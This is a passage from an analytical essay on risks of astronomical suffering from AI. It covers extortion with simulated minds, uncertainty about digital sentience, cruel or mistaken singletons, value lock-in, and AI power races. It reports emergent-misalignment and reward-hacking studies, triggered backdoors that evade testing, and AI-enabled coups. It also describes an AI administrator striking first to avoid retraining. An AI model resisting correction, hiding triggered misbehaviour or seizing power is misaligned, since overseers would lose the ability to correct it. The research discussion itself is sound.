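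If this theory is right, an AI could run a perfect simulation of a torture victim on an ordinary computer and harm nobody, while the same program on brain-like chips might cause agony. AI powers could then avoid much suffering by agreeing on which hardware to use, and might lose little military strength.

A third group of theories ties consciousness to life. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes neuroscientist Anil Seth's *biological naturalism*, which holds that perception and self-reflection give rise to consciousness only as part of an organism's effort to stay alive. A chatbot has no life to maintain. But artificial consciousness would become more likely if machines became more lifelike and began to develop and evolve on their own. Hanson's colonists, which reproduce and compete from star to star, might come much closer to this than any chatbot.

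Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological theories of consciousness by why biology is supposed to matter. One possible reason is the material living tissue is made of. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information in exactly the same way, the patient would behave as before and report the same experiences, so no experiment could show that the patient's consciousness had changed. If the material does matter, two AI powers might never be able to settle whether a simulated prisoner feels anything.

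Alternatively, biology might matter because living tissue can process information in ways that no machine can, which scientists could test. One possible difference is that signals in the brain vary continuously, while digital computers work in discrete steps. This may not be important, since the atmosphere also varies continuously and digital models still capture how hurricanes form and move. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial to consciousness. If such a feature did provide unique abilities, competing AI powers might grow living tissue to get them, and some of that tissue might feel.

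The table shows which minds could suffer according to each view.

| View | Minds on ordinary computers | Minds on brain-like chips | Humans and other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes, with the right computations | Yes, with the right computations | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | Probably not, whatever the software | Yes, with the right causal structure | Yes |
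| Living tissue matters for what it is made of | No | No | Yes |
| Living tissue matters for what only it can do | No | No | Yes |

Even if only living things can suffer, a war between machines could still cause suffering. An AI that wanted victims could breed animals or keep humans alive. This would probably take more resources than copying software, so there might be far fewer victims than if software could suffer.

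### Threats follow the target's values

Suppose two AI systems each care only about making paperclips to their own design. Neither can feel, and neither cares whether anything else can. If one threatens the other, it will threaten to melt down paperclips or destroy the factories that make them. Threatening to torture a billion minds would achieve nothing, because its opponent would not care. If no sentient beings live nearby, a war between the two systems would harm no one who can feel.

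If one of the two paperclip AIs were replaced with an AI that cares about suffering, the remaining paperclip AI would still have no interest in suffering for its own sake, but it would now have a reason to threaten to cause some. This would be true even if the compassionate AI weren't sentient, because a machine could act to prevent suffering without ever having felt any.

The compassionate AI doesn't have to take part in the war either. Two paperclip AIs might run short of metal while fighting, and one might try to extort more from a neutral power that cares about simulated minds by threatening to make such minds suffer. A war among unfeeling agents is therefore reliably harmless only if no sentient beings are within reach and no agent would give up resources to protect such beings if someone created them.

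Baumann points out that a threatener chooses its threat according to what it thinks the target values. Rivals of an AI trained to learn human preferences might therefore threaten to kill people, since they would expect this to be an effective way to violate those preferences. If the target cares most about the survival of its own copies, a threatener may prefer to threaten to delete them, and deletion could be painless.

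Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* applies this reasoning to the design of early AI systems. An AI with a complete description of human values also has the information needed to identify the worst possible violation of them, which would be the most effective threat against it. The article recommends leaving this description out of early AI systems. They could instead avoid all large effects their operators had not approved, and treat death and fates worse than death as equally bad, so that extortionists would gain nothing by threatening the worse fate.

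This protection has a drawback. One reader of the article pointed out that an AI unable to tell death from something worse would not prefer death if forced to choose. It would also not help a digital prisoner whose captor was making their life unbearable. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what humans value without also learning what they dread, since we value things by comparing them with alternatives.

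Arbital also considers giving an AI a harmless worst fear, much like a surrogate goal, but expects the AI to delete it. Once the AI realizes that its fear is the only reason others have to cause the feared event, removing the fear looks like the best way to prevent the event. Baumann thinks the AI could avoid this by committing never to change its values again, though he isn't sure how best to implement such a commitment.

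### Must the threatener prove that its victims can feel?

If Alice threatens to torture simulated minds, she may seem to need a way to prove to Bob that they are conscious, which is one of the hardest problems in philosophy. Without that proof, he could dismiss her threat as a threat to damage some software.

But Bob can take Alice's threat seriously without proof that her simulations can feel. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a button that makes a figure in a video jerk about. You think there is a 10 per cent chance that the figure is a real person; otherwise it is a cleverly disguised dummy. Most people would still want a good reason before pressing the button. If Bob thinks the same way, a 10 per cent chance that the simulations can feel may be enough to make him give in.

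Alice can also make up for Bob's doubts by threatening more minds. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are sentient, a threat against 1 million puts 500,000 expected victims at risk. If he thinks the chance is only 1 per cent, she can put the same expected number at risk by threatening 50 million. Copying software may take few resources, so his scepticism might only make her threats larger.

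She could also choose victims to suit his theory of consciousness. If he accepts integrated information theory, she could use brain-like chips, and if he thinks that only living things can feel, she could breed animals. A detailed digital copy of a human brain might persuade many targets that it can feel. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that we could reasonably think such a copy at least 50 per cent likely to be conscious and have moral interests. It also argues that it would be unreasonable to think it less than 1 per cent likely that the copy's interests are at least comparable to an ordinary human's.

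Bob could decide to ignore any threat against minds that are less than, say, 5 per cent likely to be sentient. McClelland points out that estimates of sentience have such large margins of error that we often can't tell which side of such a threshold a system falls on. If Alice knew the threshold, she would also have a reason to choose victims just above it.

The objection is right that some threats would involve no suffering. Alice could threaten Bob using programs that imitate pain but feel nothing. Chandaria and colleagues warn that AI trained to reproduce human behaviour will do so whether or not it feels anything, so its cries for help would be weak evidence that it was suffering. Bob might give in to stop the imitation, but nobody would suffer even if he refused.

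Better tests for sentience might make such bluffs impossible, but threats that are carried out could then cause more suffering. If Bob can distinguish real victims from imitations, Alice has to use real ones to be believed, whereas she may otherwise prefer imitations if they are easier to make. But reliable tests would also help powers that wanted to build unfeeling workers and soldiers. Which effect would be larger depends on how many powers made threats and how many cared enough to avoid causing suffering by accident.

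### Multiplying minds by the chance that they feel

We can estimate how many victims a war would have by multiplying the number of minds it affects by the probability that they can suffer. For example, an invading AI might capture 1 billion digital workers and run them in conditions that would be miserable for anything able to feel.

Long and colleagues illustrate how to estimate the chance that a system is conscious. If functionalism has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of being correct, and the system has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of being conscious if it is, then the overall chance is 9 to 25 per cent. Suppose that both chances are 40 per cent for the captured workers, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that conscious workers would experience their conditions as bad. The expected number of victims is then

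0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

By this calculation, capturing the workers is ten times as bad as a war that is certain to make 8 million humans suffer equally. But if the workers all have the same design, there is an 8 per cent chance that all billion suffer and a 92 per cent chance that none does, so the expected number of 80 million is not a possible outcome.

Both numbers in the calculation are very uncertain. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines evidence about an AI system with different views on what consciousness depends on. Its probabilities that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The researchers stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and isn't an empirical estimate. If the same range applied to the billion workers, the expected number of conscious workers would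 be from fewer than 10 million to about 800 million.

The number of minds is even harder to predict. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they can feel. The report's two methods suggest a range from millions to tens of billions. Multiplying 1 million minds by a 0.01 probability of being conscious gives 10,000 expected conscious minds. Multiplying 10 billion by 0.8 gives 8 billion, which is 800,000 times as many.

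Shiller also finds that unlikely scenarios with enormous populations have the most influence on the expected number of digital minds. In a typical future, most digital minds would be virtual friends, assistants and game characters. In those unlikely scenarios, many would be participants in simulations or replacements for office workers. An estimate of expected suffering might therefore depend mostly on a kind of mind that will probably never exist in large numbers.

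Multiplying the two numbers can mislead even if each is a good average, because the most numerous minds may be the least likely to feel. Suppose 900 million of the captured workers are very simple and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being able to suffer, while the other 100 million each have the 8 per cent chance used above. The expected number of victims then drops from 80 million to 8.9 million.

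It isn't clear how to count the minds that could suffer. One AI model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and Chandaria and colleagues discuss Chalmers's question of how many subjects such a system would contain. If one AI controls a million drones, there might be a million such minds or just one. Speed also matters, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain might live through almost three years of captivity in a day.

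These problems are especially serious when the probability is tiny and the number is vast. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that even a 1 per cent chance that copies of human brains have moral interests makes the expected harm of mistreating them enormous. This is a good reason for caution about creating them. But an AI that always multiplied the probability of sentience by the number of copies and acted on the result would be easy to exploit. If it thought that a certain program had a one in a million chance of being sentient, an extortionist could threaten to harm a trillion copies, which the AI would count as a million expected victims.

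We can sometimes compare expected suffering without knowing how likely digital minds are to feel. Suppose warring powers would mistreat 1 billion digital minds, and a singleton would mistreat 100 million of the same kind just as badly. The expected suffering is ten times as great in the first case, whether the chance that these minds can feel is 1 per cent or 80 per cent. The comparison is much harder if the victims differ in kind, for example if the singleton neglects simple workers while the warring powers create minds designed to suffer.

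## How a single power with mistaken or sadistic values could cause suffering

A single power might want to torture minds, or might fill its domain with suffering ones by mistake. If it only neglected its simplest workers, it might cause less suffering than warring powers that created minds to torture. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. If only one in a billion of these lived in misery, that would be 10^16 minds, more than a million times the number of humans alive today.

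### Workers and simulations that nobody cares about

An indifferent singleton has no reason to hurt anyone, but it might still cause suffering through the workers it builds. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution arrived at it in animals. A singleton might therefore build repair robots that feel pain when they damage an arm. Tomasik calls components that suffer in this way *suffering subroutines*.

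These workers might also feel very little pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative and positive emotions serve different functions. Fear makes an animal flee and disgust makes it keep away, while joy leads it to play, which builds skills and friendships that are useful later. A ruler that wanted to stay in control would have little use for workers with friends and resources of their own, so it might give them fear and disgust but no joy.

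A robot could be designed to avoid damage without suffering. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", so that damage would make a robot less happy instead of making it suffer. A program that feels nothing might work just as well. An indifferent ruler would choose whichever design used the fewest resources. The number of victims would also depend on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. A ruler would seldom create suffering by accident if it requires a sophisticated model of oneself, but an indifferent ruler might create it on an enormous scale if a simple learning program can suffer.

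The same ruler might cause suffering in simulations, which Bostrom calls *mind crime*. It could create detailed copies of humans, study their psychology in various situations, and then delete them. Even without rivals to predict, it might rerun the history of life on Earth, with all its animal suffering, to estimate its chances of meeting aliens.

A singleton also has no compassionate neighbour that could pay it to switch to painless workers, though a neighbour as indifferent as the singleton wouldn't offer to.

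### Nearly right values

An AI that wants only paperclips has little reason to create minds like ours, except as workers or for research. An AI with nearly human values might want to fill the universe with such minds, so a mistake about how they should live could affect far more of them. Bostrom calls this kind of failure *flawed realization*, and it is also known as a near miss.

Sotala and Gloor describe how an AI might learn the wrong lesson from history. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth objected that it might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned human values from such records might decide that preventing these dreams matters more than preventing pain. It might also conclude from gladiator fights that humans value cruelty as entertainment.

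A small technical error could be even worse. Suppose an AI scores every possible future by how well it satisfies human values, and aims for the highest score. If a bug reversed the sign of the score, the AI would aim for the future that humans would hate most. The same bug in an AI built to make paperclips would only make it get rid of paperclips. Arbital advises leaving a complete description of human values out of early AI systems, which would protect against both this bug and extortion.

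If near misses are much worse than complete failures, work on giving AI human values could increase expected suffering before reducing it. Suppose, for example, that an AI with completely alien goals would cause 1 unit of suffering, a near miss 100, and an AI with the right values none.

| Progress of research | Alien goals | Near miss | Right values | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5.9 |
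| Partial | 50% | 15% | 35% | 15.5 |
| Advanced | 10% | 5% | 85% | 5.1 |

The table relies on the doubtful assumption that near misses are terrible on average. Nearly every human moral view treats suffering as bad, so an AI with nearly human values would probably try to prevent it. If the AI failed to learn that people value variety, its citizens might be bored, but it would have no reason to torment them. Developers would probably notice a reversed score in testing, unless the error happened later or the AI hid it. Alien goals aren't safe either, since an AI that maximizes paperclips might run digital workers that suffer.

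Sotala and Gloor expect alignment research to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering, because an AI with the right values would try to prevent such suffering. They also suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. If the fallback goal is to reduce suffering, rivals in a divided civilization could use it to extort the AI, but a singleton would have no rivals.

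### Good intentions and uncounted minds

A singleton can have good values and still be wrong about which minds can feel. If it believed that only living tissue is conscious, it might protect every animal in its domain while running a trillion digital workers in misery. It would dismiss the workers' complaints as imitation. Sotala and Gloor describe a similar mistake, in which programmers build an AI to care only about humans or about minds sufficiently similar to human minds.

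Several powers would be more likely than a singleton to hold different theories of consciousness, and some might treat digital minds well. Their neighbours could see how little they gave up by doing so and perhaps copy them. A singleton would apply one theory everywhere. It could still let its citizens debate the theory, and it could run its own experiments, but nobody outside its control would be trying an alternative.

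A ruler might also cause suffering without making any factual mistake, because it cared about creating happiness as much as about preventing suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. If robots that couldn't suffer took a year to develop, waiting for them would lose about 3 × 10^21 potential lives. A ruler that wanted to maximize happiness minus suffering might therefore launch suffering robots immediately.

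### Sadists in power

A cruel ruler would cause suffering on purpose. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they show clear signs of at least some of four traits to an extreme degree:

- Machiavellianism, or manipulating others for one's own ends
- narcissism, or an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt
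- sadism, or taking pleasure in others' pain

Only sadism makes suffering enjoyable in itself, but the other traits can help a sadist gain power. Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people are overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because they want power more than most people do. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered the plotters hanged with piano wire. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film of their deaths and had it shown repeatedly.

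It is hard to know how much these rulers' personalities mattered. Political instability and extreme ideologies also contributed to the atrocities, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. But Althaus and Baumann point out that some people who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, adopted relatively beneficial policies. This suggests a dictator's character can make a substantial difference.

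Screening leaders for malevolence would be difficult. People diagnosed as psychopaths are often impulsive and have committed crimes, but someone callous and self-controlled can avoid prison, lie on personality tests and appear selfless for decades. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommend developing tests that are hard to manipulate.

Past dictators died, and their subordinates could disobey them. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who had obedient AI systems and could become immortal by uploading his mind into a computer. If such a person controlled the world, nobody would be left to restrain his sadism.

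### Fanatics who think suffering is deserved

A fanatic can believe cruelty is right without enjoying it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By the essay's count, fanaticism has been a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical groups and governments have been responsible for 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence. These figures depend on uncertain death tolls and debatable judgements about motives.

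Fanatics could be especially dangerous as rulers of a singleton because many want to punish their enemies even when it achieves nothing else. The essay reports a survey in six countries that measured how many people hold extreme views on punishment. Respondents counted if they agreed that we should create hell to punish evil people forever if it didn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. The analysis included 1,084 people. All three conditions were met by 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in each of the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and by 19 to 25 per cent in each of China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

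The survey doesn't show that one person in eight would build a hell, because its online samples were unrepresentative, its questions were abstract, and many participants contradicted themselves. People may also endorse things in a survey that they would never do. But a ruler with advanced AI might be able to act on such an opinion using very few resources.

The essay also describes how a religious fanatic might try to make scripture come true by building a heaven for believers and a hell for everyone else. A sycophantic AI, which tries to give its user what they want or expect, might even build them without being told to. This scenario is very speculative. Most Christians and Muslims would regard a human attempt to carry out divine punishment as blasphemy, and no serious theologian is known to have proposed it, according to the essay.

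### Seizing power with AI

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders or change sides. Obedient AI systems could replace many of them. The head of a government or an AI company could use such systems to seize power, or could secretly train obedience to one person into AI systems that everyone relies on. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that AI might enable coups that use sophisticated manipulation and very little violence.

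Most fanatical movements that gained power did so through coups or revolutions. Fanatics despise compromise, and some are willing to die for their cause. But if AI made coups easier, coups would also tempt people who are merely ambitious. The essay therefore suggests that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but that the outcome would be far worse if they succeeded.

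An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would not pursue goals of its own, but a cruel owner could count on it to carry out cruel orders. If people used an unreliable AI to seize power, they might give it control of weapons and government offices, and it might keep that control for itself. The result would still be a singleton, but with values that none of them had chosen.

### How an AI could become cruel by accident

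An AI might acquire malicious tendencies even if its makers had none. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this spread of bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

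According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, it also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues found the effect in several models, with rates as high as 50 per cent.

The apparent motive behind the code affected the result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the study, the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the original examples also taught it something about what kind of assistant to be. The researchers think that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces similar behaviour in others, but Nature Asia reports that how the behaviour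 spreads remains unclear.

Researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a specific trigger appeared in the request. These models gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. Developers could therefore test such a model thoroughly without discovering the problem. If an AI with such a hidden flaw became a singleton, people might be unable to retrain it once the flaw appeared.

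Training on less harmful examples can have similar effects. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to exploit a flaw in the scoring rather than to be good. One of them, GPT-4.1, then fantasized about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) trained the same model to express unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture. It then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

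*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy. The researchers trained models on examples that included an instruction explicitly asking for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction afterwards. The models then showed much less of the trait. The researchers think this works because bad behaviour is less surprising when someone has asked for it, so training changes the rest of the model's character less.

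The experiments undermine the assumption that an AI could become malicious only if somebody wanted it to, but they don't amount to creating a sadist. A model that recommends enslaving humans may be imitating a villain from fiction, or may favour power without valuing suffering for its own sake. The fine-tuned models in Betley's study were also inconsistent and sometimes behaved well.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now pays more attention to this danger. An earlier plan for its experimental work, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, focused mainly on suffering that AI systems might deliberately create during conflict. In 2026 the Center decided to narrow its experimental research to malevolent *personas*, characters that a model can adopt, while continuing its theoretical work on bargaining. A malevolent AI would be dangerous in either kind of civilization, since it might threaten rivals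 or, if it had none, torture its subjects.

### No escape and perhaps no end

Bostrom's warning that a bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it fits the history of the worst regimes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian fanatical governments. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, while foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Some Jewish scientists who fled Nazi Germany helped its enemies win the war. Other countries can also show people how much better their lives could be. South Koreans are more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans and far freer, though the two countries separated only in the mid-twentieth century.

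The subjects of a cruel singleton would have no outside help. The dictator's death might still bring relief, as Stalin's and Mao's did, but advanced technology could prevent that too. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its values. It could store AI minds that know the values well enough to judge new situations, keep copies in many places, and use digital error correction to prevent the copies from changing. It would also need its AI servants to remain loyal as they learned. It could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state, consult fresh copies of the stored minds about difficult decisions, and follow the majority when those copies disagreed.

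Suppose 11 AI advisers vote on a decision, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted from the original values. The chance that a majority has drifted is only about 0.03 per cent. But voting would also preserve the original values if they were cruel, and it would not correct a mistake that all 11 advisers shared.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could do this by watching everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons, forming a rival power, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. It could survive natural disasters by spreading its resources across several planets. The main remaining threats would be alien civilizations and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

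Lock-in could greatly increase the total suffering under a cruel ruler, even if the amount each year stayed the same. A regime with a 1 in 50 chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If the chance is 1 in a million, it lasts a million years on average and causes 20,000 times as much suffering.

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such stability is feasible. It would require a way to make AI systems pursue the intended values. They also acknowledge that very few people might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change, and that different people might reach similar values after enough reflection. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", although lock-in is an important part of the blog's argument about the future.

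Fanatics might be especially likely to lock in their values because they are certain they are right. A ruler who was unsure which minds could suffer would have a reason to allow further research, but a fanatic might forbid it. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could prevent its values from changing by halting progress in philosophy.

### How much weight to give cruelty

The main reason to expect indifference or error rather than cruelty is that few agents have suffering as a goal. Sotala and Gloor quote an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy" and might abandon factory farming if meat grown from cells became cheaper.

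A sadistic ruler could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one with the same resources. Suppose an indifferent ruler uses 0.01 per cent of its resources in ways that happen to cause suffering, while a sadistic ruler uses 10 per cent to cause as much as possible. Suppose also that each unit of resources causes 100 times as much suffering when suffering is the goal as when it is a side effect. The sadistic ruler then causes 100,000 times as much suffering in total. If the chance of an indifferent ruler is 50 per cent and the chance of a sadistic one is 1 in 1,000, the sadistic ruler contributes 200 times as much to expected suffering. If the chance of a sadistic ruler is only 1 in a million, the indifferent ruler contributes five times as much as the sadistic one.

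A secure ruler would also have less practical use for cruelty, but one who wanted evil people to suffer forever would not stop when they ceased to be dangerous. Dictators torture people partly to frighten rebels or extract information, and a singleton with obedient AI servants might not need to do either. However, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the suffering in Nazi, Soviet and Khmer Rouge camps often seemed to exceed what such purposes required, which suggests that a desire for punishment also played a part.

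Rivals may fail to stop a cruel power. The essay describes a future in which fanatics permanently control 1 per cent of the accessible universe, which could be enough for astronomical suffering. Their neighbours might not care about the victims, might doubt that digital victims can feel, or might believe they have no right to interfere. Even willing neighbours might be unable to help if defence is much easier than attack. North Korea's government has survived partly because it could do enormous damage to anyone who intervened.

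A good singleton could forbid cruelty everywhere and enforce the ban. Sotala and Gloor warn against instructing the first superintelligence to give every living human a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there. If 8 billion people each received a territory and only 1 in 10,000 used it for cruelty, 800,000 territories would contain cruelty. A singleton could inspect the territories for victims and otherwise let people live as they liked, provided it knew which minds could suffer.

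A single power could also preserve some of the benefits of having neighbours. It could let its provinces follow different customs, give citizens and digital workers the right to move between them, and allow critics to publish evidence that the government is wrong about which beings can feel. These freedoms would make a well-meaning ruler more likely to discover its mistakes, but they would offer little protection against a cruel one, which could abolish them at any time.

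## Whether a single power would end conflict

A singleton never has to fight an equal, since by definition it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. But powers that expect to lose may fight to stop it from forming. Once it exists, it may lose control of some of its territory or meet a civilization it cannot rule.

### A race between attack and defence

The model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein described earlier compares A, the time the first AI system needs to prepare an attack, with the second system's lag L plus the time D it needs to prepare a defence. Before either system can start preparing, it must go through a takeoff, which ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. If takeoff lasts time T for both, the first can attack at time T + A, and the second is safe from time L + T + D. A single power results if

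T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D.

T drops out, so it makes no difference in this model whether takeoff lasts a weekend or ten years. The second system can lose even if it prepares its defence as fast as the first prepares its attack, because it starts later.

We don't know how long any of these steps would take, but we may have an opinion about which would take longest. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, a forecaster expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days, with the defence taking about half as long as the attack. The forecaster might then assign these probabilities:

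| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | One power |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | One power |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | One power |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | One power |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Uncertain |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Uncertain |

The first system always wins if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, so the probability of a single power is at least 92 per cent. In the last two rows, it wins only if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

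Three assumptions matter most. In the simple model, the first system always attacks if it can, a finished defence always works, and nobody bargains.

If the first system can choose whether to attack, its decision depends on how bad failure would be. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 20. It attacks only if it estimates its chance of success at above 50 per cent. If failure would leave it no worse off than not attacking, it attacks however small the chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first system to attack in almost every case unless failure brings a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

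A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. So does a system with many rivals, since it can rule alone only by defeating all of them. With an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each of nine rivals, it would have a 39 per cent chance of defeating them all. If it defeated six and failed against three, civilization would have gone through a war and still be divided.

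Takeoff speed doesn't matter here because a finished defence is assumed always to work. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which one project leads another by six months. Each needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes superintelligent three months before its rival's AI starts to drive its own improvement. If a much more capable attacker can break through defences that would stop a slightly more capable one, an accelerating takeoff makes a single power more likely.

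The assumption that nobody bargains is harder to defend, since both sides could usually gain from a settlement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the weaker system has no reason to make concessions if the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. But this objection would be much weaker if AI systems could bind themselves to keep agreements. The leader might also keep its word because it had a lot to gain from trade.

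### Wars over who comes first

States that are building AI could face the same problem before any AI system acts for itself. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. If AI systems take over most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing. In the paper's model, superpowers would race for superintelligence until one dominates the world, one that is falling behind attacks the leader, or humans lose control of the AI.

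The weaker side is more likely to attack if it can see or predict the leader's progress, because it will eventually realize that it has one last chance to stop the leader. The leader therefore has a reason to hide its progress, but secrecy would make it harder to agree on a treaty and check that both sides were keeping it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. However, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

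Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider war unlikely. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that the state with the monopoly can attack while its rivals have no AGI to defend themselves with.

A war between superpowers would kill and injure humans, and nobody doubts that humans can suffer. But a singleton is most likely to emerge when one power is far ahead, and that lead may also make the war short. The leader might disable its rivals' computers and weapons before they can respond, and hurt few people. Two evenly matched powers could fight for years without either winning. Bostrom points out that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous, but that trying to prevent one could sometimes be too.

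### How concentrated AI is now

The United States received roughly 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, according to estimates by the research organization Epoch AI reported in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). China received 10 per cent, and all other countries together received 18 per cent.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. No AI developer came close to a monopoly. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

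A large share of the hardware doesn't guarantee dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the policy research group IAPS, argues that dominance depends on the gap in capabilities, not on who reaches superintelligence first. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, the United States is unlikely to disempower China. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers several powers more likely than one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and the leading competitors are closely matched. By the reasoning above, a small gap makes a quick victory less likely, but it could make any war longer.

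### Revolt, drift and civil war

A singleton stops being a singleton if part of it can fight the rest on equal terms. The definition therefore rules out civil war, but we can't use it to predict how often a power that seems secure will break up. The definition also allows violence that doesn't threaten the ruler's supremacy. A singleton could prevent its subjects from torturing each other, but it might not care enough to do so.

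Distance makes a large civilization hard to hold together. If a colony 1,000 light years away rebels, the news takes 1,000 years to reach the centre, and warships need at least another 1,000 years to arrive. To minds that think 1,000 times faster than humans, this delay would seem like two million years. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the ruler's attack time is at least 2,000 years, so the colony wins its independence if it can prepare a reliable defence sooner.

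Some colonies might rebel because their values had gradually drifted. If a singleton had 10,000 colonies, and each had a 1 in a million chance per year of drifting far enough to break away, it would lose one every 100 years on average. Error correction and regular resets could make the rate far lower, but over such distances each colony would have to carry them out itself, and the AI systems that detect drift could also drift.

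Copies might also fight without any drift. If each wants to preserve itself or control its own territory, their identical goals make them rivals. In Payne's war games, two copies of the same model used nuclear weapons against each other when he put them in charge of opposing states.

Subordinates near the centre may have a different reason to rebel. An AI administrator that learns of a plan to retrain it may prefer to act first, while it still has its present goals. The ruler could promise to leave it alone, but nobody could enforce the promise. Each retraining may also give the other administrators more reason to fear being next. The ruler could avoid this by building administrators that want to be retrained, provided it was right about what they wanted.

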